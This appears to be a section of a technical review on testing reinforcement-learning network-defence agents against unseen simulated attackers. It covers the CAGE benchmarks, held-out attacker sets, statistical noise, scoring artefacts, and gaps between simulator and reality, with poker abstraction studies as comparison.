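A tester can also split attackers by goal. *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2025) does this in Yawning Titan, a simulator that represents a network as a graph. The ransomware attacker tries to control at least 80% of the network, while the advanced persistent threat (APT) attacker tries to get the data on one valuable machine. Both attackers have the same five actions. One defender trained against only the ransomware attacker, one against only the APT attacker, and two against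 both. All four then faced both attackers on random networks of 50 machines.

Galinkin and colleagues conclude that what a defender learns against one goal transfers imperfectly to the other. But no defender beat the APT attacker in more than 4.6% of games, even the one trained against it, and the best win rate against ransomware was 31%. A defender that loses nearly every game to the attacker it trained against can't do much worse against a new one, so a small drop in its win rate is weak evidence of robustness.

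### Small changes to a familiar script

In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) kept one attacker, RandomMeander, out of training. It differs only slightly from Meander, a scripted attacker in the CAGE 2 competition. They had entered six learned defenders in the competition, all trained against both Meander and B-line. Meander never exploits the same host twice unless its latest attempt failed, so it doesn't retake some of the hosts it loses. RandomMeander may exploit any host it knows about, including hosts it already controls.

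Five of the six defenders scored 11% to 65% worse against RandomMeander than against Meander. The table shows scores over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps for four of the six, along with three simple defenders.

| Defender | Score against Meander | Score against RandomMeander |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Ensemble (a vote among many PPO policies) | −19.45 | −26.83 |
| Transfer Learning (one policy, trained on each script in turn) | −18.24 | −24.68 |
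| Tuned PPO (one policy, trained on both scripts in random order) | −22.82 | −37.54 |
| HPPO (one policy picks the action, another the target) | −57.89 | −42.08 |
| Fixed rule that only restores | −192.62 | −175.22 |
| Random actions | −566.41 | −428.16 |
| No action | −972.43 | −794.00 |

The simple defenders serve as a control. All three did better against RandomMeander, which wastes turns attacking hosts it already holds, so it is a weaker attacker in general. The learned defenders probably did worse against it because it was unfamiliar. The scores matter more than the changes, since HPPO improved by 27% and was still the worst of the six.

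Most of the drops are small in points, and the learned defenders still scored far better than the simple ones. But Wolk and colleagues note that even a small drop may mean that a more effective, untested attacker exists. In Meijer's experiment on a different CAGE 2 defender, the trained attacker did more than four times as much damage as Meander, which suggests how much more effective such an attacker could be.

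King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made "sleepy" versions of the B-line and Meander scripts that do nothing on about half their turns and otherwise behave as before. The score of CardiffUni, the winning CAGE 2 entry, fell by 1,982% in the worst case, even though these should be easier opponents. CardiffUni normally loses about 17 points to Meander over 100 steps, so a fall of that size in such a game would mean losing about 350.

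CardiffUni has one specialist for each script, but its selector chose the B-line specialist against the slower Meander. An attacker trained to do damage quickly might never find this weakness, because its training does little to encourage doing nothing.

King and colleagues ran the same test on their own defender, which processes the network as a graph of connected machines. It scored 50% better against the sleepy B-line than against the normal one, and about the same or slightly better against the sleepy Meander. They credit the graph, but their defender also differs from CardiffUni in that it has a single policy, with no selector that could choose wrongly. A single policy without the graph would have been a good control.

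They also trained defenders against only one script and tested them on both. Against the script they hadn't seen, the graph-based defenders did about as well as Wolk and colleagues' HPPO, which had trained on both. Matching HPPO is a reasonable standard against B-line, where HPPO lost about 18 points over 100 steps, but a low one against Meander, where it lost 58.

*General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) reports the same kind of test. A defender trained only against Meander scored −15.93 against B-line, and one trained only against B-line scored −20.76 against Meander, with a much wider spread. For comparison, the top two competition entries scored between −11 and −14 against B-line and between −17 and −19 against Meander over 100 steps. Training against one script can therefore prepare a defender fairly well for the other, so holding out either one is a fairly mild test.

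Testers can make a harder test from the same scripts by combining them. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) describes Potteiger and colleagues' RedSwitch, an attacker that starts as Meander and changes to B-line after a random number of steps. A defender that identifies its opponent only once, early in the episode, would be using the wrong specialist after the switch.

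### Near-copies in the test set

*PoolFlip* has one of the larger held-out sets, with seven attackers. In its experiments, two players fight over one resource for 100 steps. A player earns 1 point for each step it holds the resource, loses 2 points each time it tries to seize it, and loses 1 each time it checks who holds it. Neither player sees the other's moves, so a defender can lose the resource without knowing it.

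The paper's training method, Flip-PSRO, adapts PSRO to this game. In the main experiments only the defender learns, and it trains against a fixed pool of five scripted attackers. One version chooses each attacker equally often, while others favour the attackers the defender does worst against. The comparison method, iterated best response, trains the defender against the five one after another, so the defender can forget how to handle the earlier ones.

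Higher scores in the table are better. The training program counts a win only if the defender holds the resource for a set share of the time, called the ownership target.

| Defender | Mean, training attackers | Mean, held-out attackers | Worst held-out result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated best response | 23.2 | 14.2 | −19.0 |
| Flip-PSRO, equal choice | 25.8 | 27.2 | −11.0 |
| Flip-PSRO, 50% ownership target | 31.1 | 32.3 | 4.2 |
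| Flip-PSRO, 70% ownership target | 27.4 | 20.1 | −12.4 |

The paper's main comparison, 32 against 14, uses the best version of Flip-PSRO. That version also had the best training score in the table, so a developer could have picked it without looking at the held-out results. If developers use the held-out scores to choose between defenders, those attackers are no longer held out, and the developers need different ones for the final test.

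The advantage over iterated best response looks real, but the test was easy. Two defenders scored higher against the unseen attackers than against the ones they had trained on. All seven unseen attackers are training scripts with different timing, and six act less often than the original. The seventh makes six attempts per burst instead of three, and all four defenders did worst against it.

*PoolFlip* contains evidence that its held-out test would have been much harder with a faster attacker. The training set used an attacker that checks the resource every four steps, and the held-out set used versions that check every six and eight. One scripted defender scored 23.8 against the eight-step version, 5.5 against the four-step version, and −6.8 against a two-step version, which the held-out set did not include.

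The set also contains two attackers that behave almost identically. One tries to seize the resource every six steps, and the other checks every six steps and seizes it if necessary. Each of the four defenders scored within half a point of the same result against both, so the mean counts practically one result twice.

Mixing familiar attackers doesn't create a new test either. Suppose a held-out attacker plays training attacker *a*₁ in a share *w* of episodes and *a*₂ in the rest. Then

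`L(d, h) = w·L(d, a₁) + (1 − w)·L(d, a₂)`

This loss lies between two losses the tester already knows, so the new attacker can't be worse for the defender than the worse of the two old ones. *PoolFlip* notes that transfer works best when unseen opponents fall within the convex hull of the training strategies, which is the set of all mixtures of them. RedSwitch can fall outside this set because it changes strategy during an episode, when the defender may already have committed to a response.

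Testers can check how much two attackers differ by comparing their actions in the same situations. If one chooses each action with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, a standard measure is

`difference = ½ × sum over actions of |p − q|`

This measure of difference between attackers runs from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for attackers that never choose the same action. If the original B-line never idles and the sleepy version idles half the time, they differ by 0.5 in every situation, although they follow the same plan.

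A second check is to run both attackers against several very different defenders and compare the losses they cause. Attackers that cause nearly the same losses against every defender are duplicates for this test, even if their code differs. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the "unseen" result mostly repeats the training result.

Comparing actions is still useful for finding out why an attacker failed. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Lukáš, Shin and colleagues (2026) compared the actions of attackers that had trained on five ranges of network addresses and then faced a sixth. The network layout was the same, but the new addresses alone broke some learned attack strategies. Surviving an attacker that fails for this reason is no evidence that a defender is robust, so a tester should first check that each held-out attacker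 can still beat a passive defender.

### Cross-play tables

A cross-play table records how every attacker performs against every defender, like the payoff table in double oracle, but the policies can come from separate training runs. *Adversarial agent-learning for cybersecurity* (Shashkov, Hemberg and colleagues, 2023) uses one to compare six training algorithms in CyberBattleSim, an open-source simulator from Microsoft. The network had six machines, and the defender could wipe and reinstall some of them.

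A2C is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. FB-ES, CEM and (1+1)-ES are evolutionary methods, which try random changes to a neural network and favour those that work. The other two algorithms alternate A2C with an evolutionary method. Each algorithm trained one attacker and one defender together for 24 hours, and each attacker then played 100 episodes against each defender. Better attackers have higher numbers in the middle column, and better defenders have lower numbers in the last one.

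| Training algorithm | Average reward of its attacker | Average attacker reward its defender allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A2C with FB-ES | 345 | 189 |
| FB-ES | 323 | 205 |
| CEM | 293 | 216 |
| A2C with CEM | 340 | 233 |
| None (acts at random) | 38 | 279 |
| A2C | 349 | 296 |
| (1+1)-ES | 98 | 300 |
| No defender present | – | 325 |

A2C produced the strongest attacker but a defender worse than one acting at random, so training alongside a strong attacker evidently doesn't guarantee a strong defender. Readers need the rows for random play and no defender to see that 296 is a terrible result.

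The full table also shows that the best defender on average, from A2C with FB-ES, allowed the least reward to every attacker. It therefore ranks first however the attackers are weighted, so its rank doesn't depend on the two weak ones, the random attacker and the one from (1+1)-ES.

The same team's simpler simulator, SNAPT, has only three machines. There, the defenders' ranking did depend on the attacker, which a single average would hide. The three defenders trained with A2C and two versions of AlphaZero did better than a random defender against three of the weaker attackers, but worse than it against the attackers trained with the same three algorithms. One of those attackers won all 100 of its games against each of the three defenders.

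Shashkov and colleagues trained only one pair per algorithm, so they hesitate to say which differences come from the algorithm and which from luck. A tester who holds out an algorithm should train several attackers with it, using different seeds.

### How many attackers are enough

Most held-out sets are small. Wolk and colleagues used one new attacker, and King and colleagues used two. Nearly all the unseen scripts above are edits of training scripts. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* used only the competition's own attackers because designing new ones is difficult.

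A recent example is *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), which tests ways to steer a trained defender towards priorities such as confidentiality. Its unseen attackers are three versions of B-line that differ only in which servers they target. An ordinary PPO defender scored −317, −295 and −296 against them on the smallest network, so the three attackers were practically the same test.

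Simple arithmetic shows how little a small set can establish, even if its attackers are a random sample from some larger population. Suppose a share *q* of that population would beat the defender. The chance that none of *n* sampled attackers does so is

`(1 − q)ⁿ`

If a defender loses to 35% of the attacker population (*q* = 0.35), it still has about a 5% chance of withstanding seven attackers drawn independently. A defender that withstands all seven could therefore lose to up to roughly a third of the population, at 95% confidence. Bringing that upper bound below 5% requires withstanding 59 attackers, and near-copies chosen by hand don't count as independent draws.

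In CAGE 4, a tester could generate 59 attackers with little effort by drawing random settings for the standard script, FiniteStateRedAgent. The test would still measure the share of attackers that beat the defender, not the damage done by the worst one. Wrecker is one setting of that script, and a random sample could easily contain nothing like it.

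## Separating a real gap from noise and scoring artefacts

All of these tests compare average losses over simulated episodes. These averages vary between runs, so some of an attacker's apparent gain may be luck. Some may also come from the scoring rule, if the attacker triggers penalties without doing more damage to the network.

A failed search can only make the worst case look too mild, but noise can also make it look too severe.

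### What changes from run to run

Four kinds of randomness affect a measured gap, and an interval calculated from the spread between episodes covers only two of them.

| Source | What a new random seed changes | Covered by an interval over episodes? |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The network layout, users' behaviour and false alerts | Yes, if each episode has its own seed |
| Policy sampling | The actions drawn from the policy's probabilities | Yes, if the draws differ between episodes |
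| Attacker training | Which attack the search finds | No |
| Defender training | Which defender the training method produces | No |

Rice and colleagues measured the effects of the environment and of policy sampling on KEEP's scores. They ran KEEP four times on the same 100 CAGE 4 scenarios against the standard script, changing only the policy's random draws. Scores in the same scenario had a standard deviation of 59.39 points, while the differences between scenarios had a standard deviation of 21.03. Since variances add, the share due to policy sampling is

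`59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 88.9%`

An episode's score therefore depends much more on KEEP's random choices and their consequences than on whether the network was easy to defend. A few episodes contribute a lot to this share, which falls to 72% without the five most variable. The challenge's evaluation script fixes the environment seed but not the policy seed, so running the same command twice gives different scores.

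The same numbers give the standard error of a 100-episode mean, which is the typical distance between the measured mean and the true one:

`√(59.39² + 21.03²) / √100 ≈ 6.3 points`

A gap is the difference between two such means. If their errors are independent, its standard error is √2 × 6.3, or about 8.9 points, and a 95% interval extends about 17 points either side. An attacker that seems to take 15 points more than the script may therefore be no better. Two of the four KEEP runs differed by 14.9 points, although the policy and the scenarios were identical. In another pair, one run beat the other in 66 of 100 episodes, which would be statistically significant on a standard test.

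Testers often run both attackers on the same environment seeds so that differences in scenario difficulty cancel out. This is good practice, but here it would only reduce the standard error from 8.9 to about 8.4, because the scenarios cause little of the variation. Running more episodes helps more. The top two entries in the CAGE 4 competition finished 4.65 points apart, and if their scores are as noisy as KEEP's, it would take about 1,400 episodes each to tell them apart.

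Stronger attackers also make the scores noisier. Against Wrecker, the script with hand-chosen settings, the standard error of KEEP's 100-episode mean rises to 32.4 points. That is still small compared with the drop of more than 900 points that Wrecker causes, but it makes attackers of similar strength hard to rank.

The baseline run needs repeating too. Rice and colleagues found that the H-MARL run they had used as their baseline against Wrecker was by chance the best of six, 40.3 points above the average, so every comparison with that run contains the same error.

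### Retraining the defender

Rice and colleagues also repaired some faults in the released training code and trained KEEP from scratch with three seeds. After 2,000 updates, the three copies averaged −317, −219 and −190 against the standard script, a spread of 126.7 points. The 95% interval for the released copy was 22.5 points wide, but it covers only sampling variation in that copy's scores. Two of the new copies were still improving when training stopped, so part of the spread may come from differences in learning speed.

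An owner who plans to install the released copy can ignore this spread, because only that copy's weaknesses matter. But a developer who claims that a training method produces robust defenders has to account for the spread by testing several defenders trained with that method.

The training seed can determine whether extra training helps. Rice and colleagues continued training the released KEEP against a milder version of Wrecker, using three seeds. One copy scored about 70 points better than the original against that same attacker, while the others scored 52 and 124 points worse. With only one seed, they could have concluded either that training a defender on the attack that beat it helps or that it hurts.

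Published scores often come with a "±" that could mean several things. In H-MARL's −129.53 ± 44.60, it is the standard deviation between single episodes. In Trident's score for its retrained copy of KEEP, the ± 1.42 is the standard deviation between the averages of three 500-episode runs. Neither figure measures how much scores vary when a defender is retrained, and the second is about 30 times smaller mainly because it describes averages instead of single episodes.

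### Picking the strongest attacker

Suppose a tester trains ten attackers that are all equally good and scores each one over 100 episodes. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore seem to do about 1.54 × 6.3 = 9.7 points more damage than it really does. The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates:

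| Equally good attackers | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 6.5 points |
| 10 | 9.7 points |
| 100 | 15.8 points |

Copies saved during training also count as candidates, but copies from one run are often similar, which reduces the inflation. The inflation is also smaller if one attacker is clearly better than the rest.

The remedy, which McDonald used, is to score the winning attacker again on new episodes. The tester should use new seeds for both the environment and the policies, and report only the new score. Even if the tester picked the second-best attacker by mistake, the new score is an unbiased estimate of the damage that attacker does. With 1,000 new episodes, its standard error would be about 2 points.

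To estimate a Nash gap, the tester picks the attacker that does the most damage and the defender that loses least, and both choices inflate the estimate. With ten equally good candidates on each side, noise alone would add about 19 points. Failed searches lower the estimate, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel, so the tester should rescore both winners.

Pools of policies need a slightly different method, because the tester wants an interval for the largest gain from switching to any policy in the table. Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman, in *Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games*, proposed the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. For each cell, a program randomly draws as many results as were recorded, with replacement. It then rebuilds the table and recalculates the largest gain. After many repetitions, the 95th percentile of these gains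 serves as an upper bound.

In tests on games with known answers, the true gain was below this bound between 92% and 99.7% of the time, reasonably close to the intended 95%. But most of these games had only three or four strategies per player, and a University of Washington lecture warns that the bootstrap can perform poorly for extreme statistics such as the maximum. A tester with dozens of nearly equal attackers should check the method on simulated data first.

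*Bounding Regret in Empirical Games* (Jecmen, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for choosing where to run more episodes as results come in. The method keeps an interval for the gain from each possible switch. It repeatedly picks the switch whose gain could be highest and simulates whichever strategy would narrow that interval most, stopping once the interval is narrow enough. If two attackers are almost tied, it doesn't run extra episodes to find out which is better, because the largest gain is nearly the same either way. Jecmen and colleagues note that applied studies usually report the largest gain in an ad hoc way or not at all.

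A separate 95% interval for each attacker isn't enough, because with ten independent intervals, the chance that all of them contain their true values is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The certificate from Lanier and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring every simulated cell to be accurate at once, which is one reason its allowance for noise is so large.

### Losing points without losing hosts

Running more episodes doesn't fix a score that measures the wrong thing. In CAGE 4, each *Restore* that a defender requests subtracts one point from its score, a penalty missing from the challenge's published reward tables. Against the standard script, KEEP requests 77.46 *Restores* per episode, and these penalties make up 41.4% of its loss. H-MARL requests 37.20, which make up 27.3% of its loss. H-MARL scores 50.89 points better than KEEP, and 40.3 of those points come from requesting fewer *Restores*.

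The simulator can also deduct a point for a *Restore* that never happens. If a defender requests another action while its five-step *Restore* is still running, the simulator discards the request without an error message, but it still deducts the point if that request was a *Restore*. The observation described in the challenge's documentation doesn't include whether a defender is busy, so an agent built on it has to track this itself.

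KEEP and H-MARL both include a check in their code. When Rice and colleagues turned off H-MARL's check, its score fell from −136.43 to −282.41, even though the simulator carried out exactly the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes and nothing on the network changed.

Discarded actions can also distort comparisons between defenders. Rice and colleagues first tested their rule for restoring compromised hosts without checking whether the defender was busy. The rule recovered 48.7% of the extra loss that Wrecker caused KEEP but only 14.0% for H-MARL, so they concluded that H-MARL was harder to direct. But H-MARL is busy more of the time, so the simulator had been discarding more of the rule's requests. The 67% and 59% mentioned earlier come from a later version that waited until the defender was free.

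An exploit takes four steps, so a newly trained attacker faces the same problem. The standard script waits for its actions to finish, but a learning attacker that chooses at every step will have many of its choices discarded, probably making it harder to learn which actions work. Rice and colleagues have not measured this effect, but a tester should rule it out before treating a failed attack as evidence of a strong defender.

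An attacker trained to maximise the defender's loss can exploit the charge directly. It helps to split the loss it adds into two parts:

`extra loss = extra Restore charges + extra service loss and Impact penalties`

Suppose a new attacker sets off alerts that make KEEP request 50 more *Restore* actions per episode, but it never holds more hosts or disrupts more services than the script. KEEP's score falls by 27%, from −187 to −237, entirely because of the penalties for those actions. Some of Meijer's early attackers, which kept retaking one host, behaved much like this. The extra restores can be a real weakness, because reinstalling machines interrupts people's work, but they are much less serious than losing a server.

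KEEP requests about as many *Restore* actions against Wrecker as against the standard script, so charges for those actions explain practically none of the extra loss. A reader can't tell from the score alone whether a loss came from charges or from damage done by the attacker, so a tester should also report how many hosts the attacker compromised, how much service users lost, and how often *Impact* succeeded.

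These measures can rank defenders differently. Bates and colleagues trained some CAGE 2 defenders on the standard reward and others on a simpler one, which gives a point only when no host is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet. Against defenders trained on the simpler reward, the attacker held privileged access less often, with an average count of 22.28 per episode compared with 34.12. But it succeeded with *Impact* more often, 0.28 times per episode compared with 0.03. An owner who mainly cares about the operational server might reasonably prefer the defenders trained on the standard reward.

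Defenders with a better average can also do worse in bad cases. The defenders trained on the simpler reward averaged 1.29 compromised hosts per step, slightly better than 1.41 for the others. In the worst 5% of results, however, they averaged 3.11, compared with 2.02. Bates and colleagues recommend reporting such figures, but the worst 5% of results against B-line only show what happens when a defender is unlucky against that attacker, and a more damaging attacker could make those results typical.

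Counting compromised hosts only at the end of each time step misses any host that the attacker breaks into and the defender cleans within that step. Bates and colleagues therefore count compromised hosts both during and at the end of each step and use the larger number.

Even the share of *Restore* actions that hit a compromised host depends on how "compromised" is defined. For KEEP, the share is 45.6% based on the true state of the network, but 71.6% if any host with an alert since its last cleaning counts as a correct target.

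### How common these problems are

In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed how researchers apply deep reinforcement learning to security. They started with 1,603 papers and kept 66 that were on topic and had either appeared in a leading venue or attracted many citations. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 pitfalls, marking each as present, partly present or absent. They agreed 81.5% of the time before discussing their differences, and resolved ambiguous evidence in the paper's favour.

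Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8. These are the ones closest to the problems in this section:

| Pitfall | Present | Partly present | Total share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't deal with changing conditions, such as an attacker who adapts | 23 | 13 | 55% |
| Doesn't analyse variation between training runs | 38 | 6 | 67% |
| Doesn't justify using reinforcement learning | 8 | 21 | 44% |
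| Doesn't show that the gains come from the learned policy | 15 | 18 | 50% |
| Trains and tests in an oversimplified environment | 12 | 15 | 41% |

The 55% includes more than the papers with a fixed attacker, because the pitfall also covers things like changing networks and software. But the most common failure in this group was assuming that other actors, such as attackers, never change their behaviour. Only seven of the 66 papers are about autonomous network defence, and the review leaves out multi-agent reinforcement learning, which includes most co-training. The review is therefore good evidence of habits in the wider field, but it doesn't show how often claims about co-trained defenders are wrong.

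In experiments by McFadden and colleagues in MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2, defenders trained only against B-line lost 19.0 points to B-line and 104.1 to Meander. In *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, a defender trained only against B-line lost just 21 points to Meander, so how hard a test Meander is when held out of training depends on the defender.

The order of moves affected scores almost as much as the attacker did. Defenders trained to move before the attacker lost 17.2 points when they moved first in testing and 72.7 when the attacker moved first. If a tester's software orders the moves differently from the developer's, the tester could wrongly attribute about 55 points of loss to a new attacker.

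McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger statistical claims. Those numbers are suitable for claims about how well a training method works on average, but not for a search for the worst attack.

### What a report of a gap has to disclose

Rice and colleagues examined five published sets of CAGE 4 comparisons. They checked whether each identified the exact defender, the seeds and spread, the scoring rule and scenario, and the attacker. None did all four. Their own checklist adds a fifth item, whether action counts refer to requested or completed actions. A claim about exploitability needs some further details:

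- **The defender.** The exact file and code version, whether it samples its actions or takes the most likely one, and how many copies the developers trained if the claim is about the method. KEEP scores −552 instead of −187 if it always takes its most likely action.
- **The search for attackers.** The algorithms, rewards, training budgets and access to the defender, and the number of attackers trained and saved, including the failures.
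- **The gap.** The formula, the units, the baseline attacker, and which policies each side could switch to.
- **The uncertainty.** The number of episodes, the seeds for the environment and the policies, what the interval covers, and whether the winner's score comes from new episodes.
- **The damage.** Compromised hosts, service loss, successful *Impact* actions and *Restore* charges, each listed separately, along with the order of moves and what happens to actions requested by a busy agent.

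The main figures fit in a few sentences, as in this made-up result for KEEP: "We trained ten attackers and scored the strongest again on 1,000 new episodes. It took 45 more points from the defender than the standard script did (95% interval 39 to 51, for this copy of the defender only), and 12 of those points were *Restore* charges. The number of compromised hosts did not change."

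## Why a low gap in the simulated game does not cover missing attacker actions

Even a perfectly measured gap describes only the simulated game. Lanier and colleagues' guarantee for an equilibrium defender covers every attacker strategy that uses only actions on the simulator's list, but a real intruder can take actions that aren't on it.

### The worst case has two parts

Let *S* be the set of attacker policies that use only the simulator's actions. Let *M* be the set of policies that use at least one real action that the simulator lacks. If the simulator is accurate about the actions it does contain, the defender's worst loss on the real network is

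`max( max over a in S of L(d, a), max over a in M of L(d, a) )`

A measured gap constrains only the maximum over *S*. Fresh attackers, policy pools and held-out attackers all act through the simulator, so none of them can play a policy from *M*, even with more training or more episodes.

*M* can be very large even if only one action is missing, because an attacker can combine that action with all the others. In CAGE 2, an intruder who found a way around one of the firewalls between subnets could still use the ordinary exploits on the other side, at any time and in any order.

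The 2τ bound on payoff error and the certificate from Lanier and colleagues don't cover missing actions either, because both apply only to entries in a payoff table and a missing action has no entry.

If an attacker action missing from the simulation hurts every possible defender equally badly, a defender's exploitability in the real game can be zero even though its losses are heavy, so the network's owner should also look at the defender's worst loss.

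### How closing the gap can make a defender worse

Suppose that in the small game from earlier sections, a real intruder also has an action X that the simulator lacks.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | X (not in the simulator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender D1 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Defender D2 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 14 |

A defender that plays D1 with probability *p* loses 14 − 10*p* on average to X. Without X, the equilibrium defender has *p* = 5/12. With X, the most damaging attacks are A3 and X, and the best defender makes their losses equal:

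`3 + 6p = 14 − 10p`, so `p = 11/16`

| Defender | Worst loss in the simulator | Exploitability in the simulator | Loss to X | Real worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's equilibrium (*p* = 5/12) | 5.5 | 0 | 9.83 | 9.83 |
| Even mixture (*p* = 1/2) | 6 | 0.5 | 9 | 9 |
| Best real mixture (*p* = 11/16) | 7.125 | 1.625 | 7.125 | 7.125 |
| D1 alone (*p* = 1) | 9 | 3.5 | 4 | 9 |

Replacing the even mixture with the simulator's equilibrium removes the last half point of simulated exploitability and adds 0.83 points to the real worst loss. Even D1 alone, which has the highest simulated exploitability in the table, has a lower real worst loss than the equilibrium. A3 does the most damage to D1, so the solver shifts probability to D2, the defender that X hurts most.

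Closing the gap can also reduce the loss to X. If D1 lost 14 points to X and D2 lost only 4, the simulator's equilibrium would lose 8.17 points to X, while the even mixture would lose 9. A tester who doesn't know the missing action can't tell which case applies.

### Which modelling errors have a bound

A simulated game can have many other errors, some of which are much easier to handle because every real attacker policy still has a counterpart in the simulator.

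| Error | Example | Can a tester bound the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payoffs | An outage costs more than the score implies | Yes, from the size of the payoff errors |
| Wrong probabilities | An exploit works 60% of the time instead of 50% | Yes, but the bound is loose for long episodes |
| Wrong alerts | The real detector misses more intrusions | Yes, in the same way |
| Wrong attacker behaviour | The intruder makes more mistakes than expected | Yes, because the worst case covers every simulated policy |
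| Attacker sees too little | The real intruder can read the defender's alerts | Not from the simulated payoffs |
| Missing action | The real intruder has X | Not from the simulated payoffs |

Suppose the simulated loss for every pair of policies is within δ of the real loss. A defender's real worst loss can then be at most δ higher than its simulated one, and the best guarantee can be at most δ lower. In a zero-sum game,

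`real exploitability ≤ simulated exploitability + 2δ`

For wrong probabilities and alerts, imagine running the same two policies in the simulator and on the real network. At each step, let ε be the largest difference between the two sets of probabilities for what happens next, including alerts. (This is the same 0-to-1 measure that the section on held-out attackers used to compare policies.) The two runs can share their random draws so that they diverge with probability at most ε per step. By step *t*, the chance that they have diverged is at most *t*ε. If no step can cost more than *c* points, then over *T* steps

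`δ ≤ c·ε·(1 + 2 + … + T) = c·ε·T(T + 1)/2`

With 100 steps, at most 1 point per step and ε = 0.001, δ is at most about 5 points out of 100. With ε = 0.01, the bound rises to about 50 points, which makes it nearly useless. Treating a missing action as a very wrong probability makes the bound even weaker. If X replaces a turn in which the simulated attacker does nothing, ε can be 1, and the loss could be anywhere in the full range.

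Moderate errors in probabilities often do much less harm than the bound allows. *Gather or Act?* (2026) distorted the probabilities behind incident-response decisions in cyber-physical systems (physical systems controlled by computers). Multiplying or dividing the prior odds by about 2.7, or giving the evidence somewhat too much or too little weight, did no measurable harm across all decisions. But in a harder set of cases, one such shift did significant harm, and so did committing to a single cause. The moderate distortions changed how likely each cause seemed without removing any cause from the list.

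A wrong model of how the attacker chooses can be fairly harmless. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) tested a defender that assumes the attacker makes mistakes in a particular pattern. When the mistakes followed a different smooth distribution, this defender still did better than one that plans for a perfectly rational attacker. It did worse against two attackers that concentrate on one best option, but its payoff was only 0.12 to 0.24 lower. All the attackers had the same options.

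*Belief-State Engine* (2026) explains that planners can also treat uncertain probabilities as hidden variables and estimate them along with the network's state. But it warns that if the model is outright misspecified, "none of the guarantees survive".

The effect of some missing actions can be bounded because they closely resemble actions in the model. *Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games*, by Kroer and Sandholm, gives bounds on the quality of the result when a designer replaces a continuous range of actions with a few points. For example, a simulator might let an attacker scan at only three speeds. If rounding every real speed to the nearest simulated one never changes the total loss by more than 2 points, the missing speeds can add at most 2 points to the worst loss. An unknown way into a server has no such nearest action in the simulator, so this kind of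 bound does not cover it.

### What happened when poker programs left out bets

Poker researchers have long solved a smaller version of the game and then used the solution in the full one. Because they know the full rules, they can measure what the smaller game leaves out.

Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues tested this in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (2009). They used Leduc poker, which has only six cards, so they could compute exploitability exactly. In their no-limit version, each player starts with 12 chips and has 12 possible bet sizes. The smaller games allowed between one and four of those sizes. If the opponent made any other bet, the player treated it as one of the allowed sizes.

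Every strategy in the table is an equilibrium of its own smaller game, so its gap there is practically zero. The entries show each strategy's exploitability in the full game, in thousandths of a chip per hand.

| Bets allowed in the smaller game | Both players limited to them | Only the player limited; opponent has all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| All-in | 238.0 | 5.7 |
| Pot-sized and all-in | 373.3 | 2.8 |
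| Half-pot, pot-sized and all-in | 185.4 | 2.8 |
| Pot-sized, double-pot and all-in | 255.4 | 0.4 |
| All four | 94.0 | 0.4 |

Adding a pot-sized bet to the all-in game made the solution much more exploitable, although the larger game is closer to real poker. Allowing all four bets eventually made it less exploitable, so a more detailed model can help, but adding detail doesn't always reduce exploitability.

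The last column shows that the opponent's missing bets caused nearly all the exploitability. A player that could only go all in, but had prepared for an opponent with every bet, was exploitable for 5.7. When Waugh and colleagues tried the reverse, a player with all 12 bets that had prepared for an opponent with only two was exploitable for 390.4, because its extra bets helped it take advantage of limits that a real opponent doesn't have.

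Waugh and colleagues prove that if the opponent's side of the model is complete, giving the player more options never makes its equilibrium strategy more exploitable. The same guarantee applies to the defender in a zero-sum network game, but only if the simulator includes all of the attacker's actions. Leaving out some of the defender's responses may produce a weaker defender, but it doesn't remove the guarantee. Waugh and colleagues also note that solving a large game with even one complete side is usually infeasible.

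Two strategies with a zero gap in the same smaller game can also differ widely in how exploitable they are in the full one. In a version of Leduc with fixed bet sizes, Waugh and colleagues modelled an opponent that couldn't tell a queen from a king. The equilibrium their solver found was exploitable for 345.7 in the full game, while another equilibrium of the same model was exploitable for 232.9. The modelled opponent lacked information instead of bets. An attacker that can't see something in the simulator can't react to it, so this model also leaves out policies that a real attacker could use.

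Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, made the same comparison in limit Texas hold'em, a game people actually play, which has almost 10^18 states. They found a way to compute exact best responses. Each calculation took about 76 days of processor time, split among 72 processors. Seven programs from the 2010 computer poker competition were exploitable for between 135 and 422 thousandths of a big blind per game, while a strong professional aims to win at least 50. Six of the seven were designed to approximate an equilibrium.

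Johanson and colleagues also measured the exploitability of strategies while a solver was still improving them. In the smaller game, exploitability kept falling, as the algorithm guarantees. In the full game, it fell quickly at first and then rose slowly and steadily, which measurements in the smaller game alone would not have shown. They describe this as a form of overfitting, in which a strategy gets better in the game it trains on and worse in the game where it will play.

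Training with a slightly wrong payoff even made one strategy less exploitable. The strategy was trained as though every win were worth 7% more, and it was exploitable for 227 in the real game, compared with 235 for an ordinary equilibrium of the same smaller game. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the change may have hidden some of the errors from simplifying the game.

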